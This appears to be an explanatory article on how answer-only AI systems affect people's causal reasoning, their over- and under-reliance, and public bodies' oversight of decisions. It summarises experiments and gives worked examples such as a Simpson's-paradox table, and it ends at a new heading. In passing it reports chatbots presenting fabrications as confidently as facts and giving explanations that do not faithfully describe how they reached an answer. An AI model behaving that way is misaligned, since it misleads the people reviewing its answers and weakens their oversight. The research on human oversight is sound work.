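# How AI systems that answer without explaining affect human causal reasoning and the oversight of collective decisions

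## What an answer-only AI system is and what causal reasoning requires

An answer-only AI system is an AI system, or a way of using one, that gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. For example, a bank's model may return only a credit score, or a chatbot may give a student only the final number for a fractions problem. Such answers are often correct, and for many purposes a correct answer is all people want. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers study whether people who receive these answers can tell wrong ones from right ones, what they can still do without the system, and whether a public body that uses it to make decisions can find its own mistakes. Most experiments measure which answers people accept or how well they later perform alone. Few directly measure whether people understand causes, so much of the argument about causal reasoning relies on inference.

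A system can also give steps or hints and leave the conclusion to the user, or it can give both the steps and the conclusion. The psychologist Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbot help in these formats, which he called instruction-only, answer-only and combined. For the problem 5/6 − 1/3, the answer-only reply is "1/2". The instruction-only reply is to put both fractions over six and subtract. The combined reply gives the method and the result.

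The same chatbot can work in all of these ways. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5 in a sidebar next to a series of fraction problems. They preloaded it with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result by typing "answer?", but they were told to use the assistant however they liked. Of the 308 people who had the assistant in the second experiment, 61% reported afterwards, in a multiple-choice question, that they had mainly used it to get answers directly, 27% that they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% that they had not used it at all. So GPT-5 was an answer-only system for most of these people and something closer to a tutor for about a quarter. Because the figures are self-reported and participants chose how to use the assistant, the split alone doesn't show how either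 use affects people. Developers and employers can also determine whether users see only an answer. A developer can instruct a chatbot to hold back the final result, and an employer can buy a system that produces reasons but pass only the score on to staff.

### Two kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" can mean a statement of why an answer is right or a statement of why the system gave it. People often confuse the two.

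The reason an answer is correct can be very different from the reason a system gave it, as Liu and colleagues' sidebar assistant shows. The answer to 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 because 1/3 equals 2/6, and 5/6 less 2/6 is 3/6. The assistant gave 1/2 at least partly because researchers had put the solution in its instructions. Only the first explanation would help someone solve another fraction problem, but sometimes people need the second kind. In a well-known case from 2017, an image-recognition system labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. Explaining why "horse" was the right label would not have revealed that the system would fail on a horse without a tag.

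In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On his account, a factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, is accompanied by a change in the outcome or its probability. For example, if better references would have got a rejected applicant the job, with everything else unchanged, then the references explain the rejection. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the software stores information about references, just as someone can understand a volume switch without understanding the circuit behind it.

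Opacity on this definition comes in degrees and differs from person to person. An institution may not disclose how it uses a system, the person affected may lack the training to follow an available explanation, or the system may be too complicated for its own developers to understand. In each case, Vaassen notes, a result is harder to question when nobody can point to where the process went wrong. That weakens contestation, in which a person formally challenges a decision that affects them.

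"Answer-only" and "opaque" mean different things. A welfare office that prints only a total score on its letters is using an answer-only system, but if the office has published the points formula, anyone can work out where the total came from. A chatbot that writes a page of steps is not answer-only, but it may still be opaque, because the steps may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how the system reached its answer.

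### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk with forty files to close by five o'clock, for example, may distrust the software and follow it anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They argue for measuring reliance separately from trust, since people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

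Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance is best measured as a share of the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance as a share of its right ones. In an invented example, a system advises a clerk on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. The clerk accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The under-reliance rate is therefore 4 in 80, or 5%, and the over-reliance rate is 15 in 20, or 75%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the over-reliance, because the clerk makes 81 correct decisions, one more than the system alone. The clerk's 91% rate of agreement with the system would not reveal it either, because that figure combines accepted right answers with accepted wrong ones.

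In some of those 15 bad acceptances, the clerk may have made the same mistake without the advice. To separate these cases, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the advice, then decide whether to revise. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. These experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary use, because someone who has just worked out an answer is probably better placed to judge the advice than someone who sees the advice first.

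### Three causal questions

Causal reasoning is working out what produces what, what would change if one acted, and what would have happened otherwise. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl divides it into three levels by the kind of question asked. The lowest level is association, or what goes with what. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, even if nobody knows why. The next level is intervention, or what happens if we act. A shop cannot read the effect of doubling its prices directly from old sales figures, because the reasons prices rose in the past also affected what customers did. The highest level is counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

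Pearl's notation distinguishes observing from intervening. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that we make x happen. The two can differ widely, and we cannot work out the second from observational data alone, however much we have, without some assumption about what causes what. Experiments can measure the second directly, but we cannot use them to answer counterfactual questions about individuals, since nobody can rerun the same week without the drug for the people who received it.

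Pearl's essay addressed the machine learning of 2018, and his assessment of what such systems can do is now out of date. His point about evidence does not depend on that assessment, and it applies to a town council as much as to a neural network.

### An invented example: which programme to fund

Suppose a council has to choose between two job-training programmes, A and B. This is a collective decision, one that a group makes or that a public body makes on behalf of many people. The council gives last year's records to an AI system, asks which programme to fund, and gets the answer "B". Here are the records.

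| Participants who found work | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| With work experience | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Without work experience | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

In the bottom row, B does better by 14 points. But A does better by 10 points among experienced people and by 10 points among inexperienced people, and everyone belongs to one group or the other.

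Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups, and the weights can differ between columns. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72 for B. B's programme looks better because four-fifths of its participants arrived with experience, and experienced people find work more easily under either programme.

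To compare the programmes themselves, one gives both columns the same weights. The 200 people in the records divide evenly, 100 with experience and 100 without, so each weight is one half:

P(work | do(A)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(work | do(B)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

With an even mix of participants, then, A would place 70% and B 60%. If A had received B's participants, it would have placed 82 of them, compared with B's 72.

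"B" is a correct answer to the question about association. A councillor who knows only which programme former participants attended would be right to think that those from B are more likely to have a job. But the council is deciding which programme to fund, so it needs to know how each would affect the town's unemployed. Asking that question exposes the mistake, because it leads someone to ask whether the two programmes started with similar people.

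The counterfactual question is harder still. Of the 12 inexperienced people who went through B and found no work, how many would have found work in A? This is the question that matters when a participant complains of having been sent to the wrong programme. If the inexperienced people in both programmes were alike, A would have placed about 10 of B's 20, where B placed 8. Those 10 might include all 8 of B's successes, in which case only 2 of the 12 would have found work in A. Or all 10 might come from the 12. The answer could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 10, and even a flawless experiment would not narrow that range if it found the same success rates.

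The correction also assumes that participants had their work experience before they enrolled, which the figures don't show. Suppose instead that "with work experience" meant a work placement that the programme itself had arranged. Then B's success in arranging placements would be part of its effect, and splitting the table by placement would hide that part. If the participants were otherwise alike, the bottom row would be the right one to read, and the council should fund B. The same figures fit both explanations, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, no statistical test separates them. Someone has to know what the row labels mean and in what order things happened, and also ask about differences that nobody recorded, such as motivation.

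Reversals like this occur in real data about job training. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, describe records from a government-funded programme in the United States whose participants earned less overall than non-participants. Yet among Black people, participants earned more than non-participants, and the same was true among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined the programme more often. An official who read only the overall comparison might have closed a programme that was helping. Administrators know that such comparisons can mislead, and the US Department of Labor's *Statistical Adjustment Model Methodology* (2018) adjusts states' performance targets for local labour markets and the characteristics of the people they serve, to separate these from what programme managers can control.

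Without such a routine, people are not good at spotting the reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey by the philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues in which only 12% of university students correctly said that a pattern in both subgroups need not hold in the total. Other experiments it describes found that people struggle to take a third factor into account even when given prominent cues to its relevance. The reason is disputed, though it makes little difference to the council which side is right. Pearl thinks people hear a claim about what they would observe as a claim about what would happen if they acted. Under the second reading, a reversal is impossible, provided the action does not change who is in which group. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply that people are just as surprised when the example concerns red and blue marbles and involves no causes, which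 suggests a plain mistake about proportions.

Nothing in the answer "B" would prompt the council to ask about the participants or their experience. A hint such as "compare people with similar work histories" would have led it to the top two rows. An explanation of why the system gave its answer, which was that it ranked the programmes by the share of all participants who found work, might have done the same. An explanation of why the answer is supposedly right could have made things worse, because "B placed 72% and A only 58%" is true and sounds like a reason to choose B. People do so badly with three-variable problems that some councils would have funded B even after reading the hint or the first explanation. A better system might have adjusted for experience itself and answered "A". The council would then have funded the right programme without knowing why, which the legal scholar Jonathan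 Zittrain calls intellectual debt, and it would have been no better prepared for a year when the system's answer was wrong.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, suspects that public offices are moving towards this position. That shift would be part of a longer chain of effects, which is so far a hypothesis. People who get answers without reasons check them less, so they accept more of the wrong ones. They also practise less, so their unaided performance (how well they do a task after the AI has been taken away) declines, as does their understanding of what causes what. Groups and public bodies that depend on these people then lose oversight, the ability to notice, question, stop and correct decisions involving an AI system.

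## How people rely on answers given without reasons

Experiments give some support to the first step in that chain, that people check answers less when they come without reasons. In a 2026 summary of his 2024 comparison of chatbot formats, Spatola wrote that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

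That fits the hypothesis, but people who get only an answer both lack the method and have something to copy. People who get only instructions have to do the work themselves, and may well notice when the instructions make no sense. The extra reliance on direct answers could therefore come from the missing reasons or from having an answer to copy. Experiments that add explanations to recommendations, which the next section covers, separate the two better because everyone in them has an answer to copy.

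### Why reliance can outlast accuracy

People keep following a system after it has started to fail, often because they receive only answers and have no way of knowing that it has. A wrong "1/2" looks the same as a right one, and people can only tell them apart by solving the problem, which is the work they were hoping to avoid. After a long run of good answers, checking seems like a waste of time, but without it people don't collect the evidence that would show the run had ended.

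Chatbots make this worse, according to the review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), because they can present fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts. Spatola argues that productivity targets and managers' approval can make following the system reasonable for an employee, even when it is bad for the institution. Reliance can also grow quickly. Qian and Wexler (2024) found that people relied more on a chatbot as a single task went on.

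People agree with a system somewhat more often when they are told it has a better record. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, the workers guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's yes or no, and could then change their guess. Some workers were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy differed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports that workers agreed with the model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

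Halfway through, a screen showed the workers their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. After that, the advertised figure mattered less, but every group agreed with the model more often than before, including the people who had expected 95%. Yin and colleagues' best explanation, from an exploratory analysis, is that people compare the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had done as well as the model, so even a disappointing score gave most people a reason to follow it more.

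In a later experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied the model's accuracy in the first half and gave everyone identical predictions in the second. People followed the model more if it had done better in the first half, regardless of the accuracy they had read about beforehand. According to Buijsman's figures, agreement was about 75% after a first half in which the model was right 55% of the time, and 85–90% after a perfect one. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since people and the model often reach the same guess independently. Still, a model that had done little better than chance kept much of its influence, even though people had seen how well it did. Clerks and students who use answer-only systems seldom get that information.

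People also underestimate how often they use AI and overestimate how much time it saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks, some as simple as adding 27 and 56. One group said they would want AI help with 33% of the tasks, while a separate group, who did the tasks with a chatbot available, used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. People expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions, it made people about 10 seconds slower, largely because writing the prompt took so long.

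Experience didn't correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were also more inclined to think AI was faster. These studies measured how often people asked for help, not how often they accepted wrong answers. A quicker interface could also turn the time loss into a gain. Still, the studies suggest that people who use AI a lot won't necessarily learn when they would be better off without it.

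### The recruiters who had too good an assistant

Checking takes effort, which seems less worthwhile the better a system is. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents a small mathematical model of this. A recruiter sees a recommendation about a candidate and can either act on it or spend effort C to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so checking is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

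Suppose C is 0.1. If a recommendation is 85% likely to be right, the recruiter checks it and always decides correctly. If a better system makes the recommendation 92% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts it without checking, since 0.92 is more than 0.90, and 8% of these decisions are wrong. The better system leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter behaves sensibly. An employer who cared only about correct decisions, and didn't have to do the checking, would want the recruiter to check.

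To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua's model assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Real checks are much less reliable, so he also ran an experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at maths. Some recruiters got no AI help. The others got recommendations from an AI system and knew whether it was right about 75%, about 85% or practically all of the time. Each recruiter judged 12 applications for practice, with feedback, and then 32 without feedback, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

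The table gives approximate results for those 32 applications, calculated by adding Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.5% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.5% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes people decide worse, though people often cite it as proof. The HBS AI Institute, in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking". Recruiters did spend clearly more time on each application, about 50% more, with the 75% system than with the better one. But the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, and if the two systems were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The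 75% group came out ahead only when Dell'Acqua also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, and that result was at the edge of statistical significance. The number of clicks, his other measure of effort, didn't differ reliably either.

The time figures also fit a different explanation from the one the title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker system made people slow down. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the accuracy figure may not have been the cause. Recruiters read in their instructions that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

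The recruiters' scores are a bigger problem for the idea that the 85% group fell asleep. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. These recruiters scored about ten points less, so they must have overruled right recommendations much more often than they caught wrong ones. The group with the near-perfect system was told that the recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, but still overruled about 15% of them. The recruiters were professionals who stood to earn more by being accurate.

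### Keeping one's own answer

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues studied this opposite failure directly by asking 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person answered before and after seeing the AI's verdict. About half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. The relevant results here come from the other half, who saw only a statement such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake".

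These people kept their answer 72% of the time when they had started out right and the AI was wrong, and 70% of the time when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. The similar rates suggest that people could hardly tell good advice from bad and mostly stuck with their first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw the advice and 53.9% after.

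Buijsman presents this as a case of people ignoring a system much more accurate than they were, because the AI scored 86% on the full collection of reviews. However, the researchers deliberately chose the reviews participants saw so that someone who always followed the AI would have scored only about 50%. Participants therefore lost little accuracy by sticking to their own judgments. They lacked a way to tell when to defer to the AI, and a one-line verdict doesn't give them that.

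Having to answer first probably made people more stubborn than they would be in ordinary use, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also finds that people who disagree with correct AI advice adopt it too rarely. It compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This procedure uses the AI's correct answers more often, which suggests that trusting AI too much is not the only problem.

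The same person can rely on AI recommendations too much in one case and too little in another. A recruiter may accept a wrong recommendation about one candidate and overrule a correct one about the next.

### When a human reviewer improves on the AI

Whether it helps to have a person review an AI's answers depends on the balance between these two errors. For yes-or-no questions, the arithmetic is simple. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. Then:

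final accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − w)

The first term counts the right answers the reviewer accepts. The second counts the wrong answers the reviewer rejects, because rejecting a wrong "yes" gives a correct "no". With more than two options, the formula gives a best case, because the reviewer might replace one wrong answer with another.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones would accept 855 of the right answers and catch 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Final accuracy would be 86.5%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone. If the same reviewer accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, they would catch 60 of them, and final accuracy would be 91.5%.

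Subtracting a from the formula shows when review helps. The reviewer improves on the AI only if

(1 − a)(1 − w) > a(1 − c)

or, in words, if the reviewer catches more wrong answers than he or she throws out right ones. It follows that over-reliance alone can never pull the pair below the AI. A reviewer who accepts everything has c = 1 and w = 1, and scores exactly a. Whenever a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone on yes-or-no questions, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, the person has rejected too many right answers. Over-reliance is the reason that review fails to fix the AI's mistakes, and under-reliance is the reason that it adds new ones.

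Recent experiments suggest realistic values for w. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw advice without explanations overrode it in 40.0% of the cases where it was wrong, so w was 0.60. If the AI is 90% accurate and the reviewer accepts 95% of its right answers, final accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than with no review. The 95% is an assumption, and w will vary from task to task.

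Institutions would most want to send people the cases where the AI is unsure, so it would help if people caught more errors there. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right. It did not significantly raise their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, where they adopted wrong answers from the model more often than not.

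### What happens as systems improve

As the AI gets more accurate, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject. The next table shows the largest share of right answers a reviewer can reject before review does more harm than good.

| Accuracy of the AI | If the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 13% |
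| 90% | 11% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

When an AI is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who never misses an error has to accept about 99 of every 100 right answers to avoid lowering accuracy. None of the people in these experiments came close to that. A very good reviewer might catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject only 5% of right answers. With a 90% accurate AI, this reviewer would raise accuracy to 94.5%, and two-thirds of the objections would be justified. With a 99% accurate AI, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to just under 95%. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer would object to 585, and the AI would be right in 495 of those.

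For some tasks, people should surely stop reviewing very accurate systems, and Collins draws this conclusion for simple predictions like the recruiters'. But the formula counts every mistake equally, and many institutions wouldn't. If an AI recommends stopping a family's benefits, a reviewer who wrongly objects may only delay a correct decision, while one who wrongly accepts leaves the family without money. For the reviewer in the last example, review is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does at least five and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Mistaken objections also do much less harm if an objection triggers a second look instead of reversing the decision.

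The formula also treats the AI's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy can fall when the rules change or a different group of people starts applying. Suppose a system that is normally 99% accurate drops to 70% without anyone announcing it. An office that accepts every answer also drops to 70%. A reviewer who accepts 99% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones would keep the office at 96.3%. In a normal year, the same reviewer would lower the office's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

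An office would gladly accept that tradeoff, but it may not be able to find a reviewer who accepts only 10% of wrong answers. The rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was 60%, and wrong advice can't have been rare there, since people regularly overrode it. The office reviewer would have seen one wrong answer in every hundred for years, usually without learning which one it was. If Spatola's finding carries over from a chatbot experiment to years of office work, which none of these studies has tested, the reviewer would be worst at spotting errors when the system began to fail.

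## When explanations help people catch wrong answers

Adding an explanation could help when a one-line verdict gives people nothing to check. If the answer is wrong, the explanation should be flawed too, and people should notice the flaws.

Early tests of this idea were disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions like those used in American law school admissions. About 100 people did each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that seemed to have led to the system's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

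On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, they improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so people seem to have agreed with it more often. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%. The paper tentatively suggests that this was because most of those mistakes were already obvious to people. Workers learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have seen a few obvious mistakes and started to ignore the AI.

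The researchers also tried showing arguments for the AI's top two answers whenever its confidence was below the median. These were the right reviews to target, because the less confident half of each set of 50 contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often there, but their overall accuracy didn't rise. The AI was right about the other 18 reviews in that half, so doubting it more in general didn't help people who couldn't tell which seven recommendations to reject.

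### What makes an answer worth checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a reasonable choice. People can accept an AI's answer without effort, mistakes included, or work to catch mistakes by solving the problem themselves or checking the answer, using an explanation if there is one. They compare these options, often without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems to offer more for the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. If following it takes as much work as solving the problem, people have no more reason to check than before. On this account, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in the early experiments because the reviews were already easy to judge, while the arguments about the logic questions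 were hard to assess.

Dell'Acqua's model gives the same result. The recruiter who accepted the 92%-reliable recommendations unchecked would start checking them if an explanation halved the effort of checking to 0.05, because 0.92 is less than 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route to that exit, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and one study varied the pay for a correct answer.

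The next table compares over-reliance under pairs of conditions. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions under the first condition. The differences come from a statistical model and are not percentage points, so it matters most whether each interval includes zero.

| Comparison | People | Difference in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only vs highlighted route, easy mazes | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
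| Suggestion only vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent vs 50 cents per correct answer, hard mazes | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Suggestion only vs highlighted route, hard mazes with bonuses | 114 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

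A highlighted route clearly helped people catch wrong answers on the hardest mazes, and it helped again in the study with bonuses. Written directions described the same kind of route but were tedious to follow, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between people who got them and people who got no explanation. Higher pay also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

These results support the idea that checking has to take little effort and be worthwhile for explanations to help. They give less support to the claim that explanations help more as tasks get harder. The researchers predicted a benefit on medium mazes but didn't find one, and the intervals for the three maze sizes overlap so much that the benefit could be the same in all of them. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions on easy mazes to begin with, so explanations had less room to help there.

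Another of the studies measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, worth five or ten cents, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So people valued an explanation more when it saved them more work.

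In a small exploratory study, the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently reject an answer when they can see it is wrong, but any software that can colour the illegal part of a route could itself have rejected the suggestion.

Mazes are close to an ideal case for explanations, because a valid route fully proves that an exit is right and a false route has to cross a visible wall. A highlighted word such as "delicious" is weak evidence of whether a beer review is positive overall. The routes in the studies also always showed exactly where a wrong suggestion failed, which real explanations seldom do.

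### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots add an unrequested explanation to most answers, usually saying why the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a reply to each from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared the replies using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

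The last column of the table applies the same rates of agreement to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall | Correct overall if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
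| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis that people accept wrong answers because the reasons are missing. Explanations also made people more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%. Dell'Acqua's model is also consistent with this, because a persuasive explanation can make an answer seem so likely to be right that people don't think it's worth checking.

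Sources had a better effect, making people agree more with Theta's right answers and less with its wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, though this was higher than the 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was right half the time. With a 90% accurate chatbot, most errors would come from people rejecting right answers, so explanations would help more, and the best format would include both explanations and sources. Even then, people would score only 74%, compared with the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. This calculation assumes that people would respond to a more accurate chatbot as they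 did to Theta. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers probably seemed unusually plausible.

Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent, and 73% when there was no explanation (averaged over answers with and without sources). So people agreed with wrong answers about as often with a contradictory explanation as with none. The contradictions arose by chance in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so some of the difference may be due to the particular questions.

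Asking a chatbot to explain further may not help much either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants accepted 9 of the 13 wrong answers in its first responses. They then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one in only 3 of 47 cases, though they became more confident in 19. Checking sources was more useful. One participant who did so discovered that ChatGPT had given the wrong size for a Go board.

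### Evidence on the same screen

People may look at evidence more often if they don't have to follow a link to it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two relevant documents on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, people chose to use the verdict or to "do more research".

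People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they had an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when they had neither. These differences could be due to chance. Their use of right verdicts also barely differed, ranging from 71% to 76%.

Most people in each group opened every evidence document: 83% in the group without explanations, and 55% and 57% in the other two. So explanations partly replaced reading the evidence, but didn't measurably change how often people used wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the verdicts successfully whatever explanation they got. That may be true, but the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because everyone had it. People over-relied on the AI much less often than in the Theta experiment, but asking for more research is also easier than finding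 the right answer.

In early trials, the researchers asked people only whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make them pay attention to it. These trials suggest that good evidence may make the AI's verdict unnecessary for some tasks. But people could still misjudge the evidence. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

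Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that human raters in earlier tests generally found the explanations of uncertainty less repetitive and more helpful. But in the thesis's fact-checking study, the explanations didn't significantly change which verdicts people used. Sun therefore separates an explanation's plausibility (how clear and convincing it seems) from its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goal), neither of which guarantees that it is faithful.

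### Explanations that leave out the real reason

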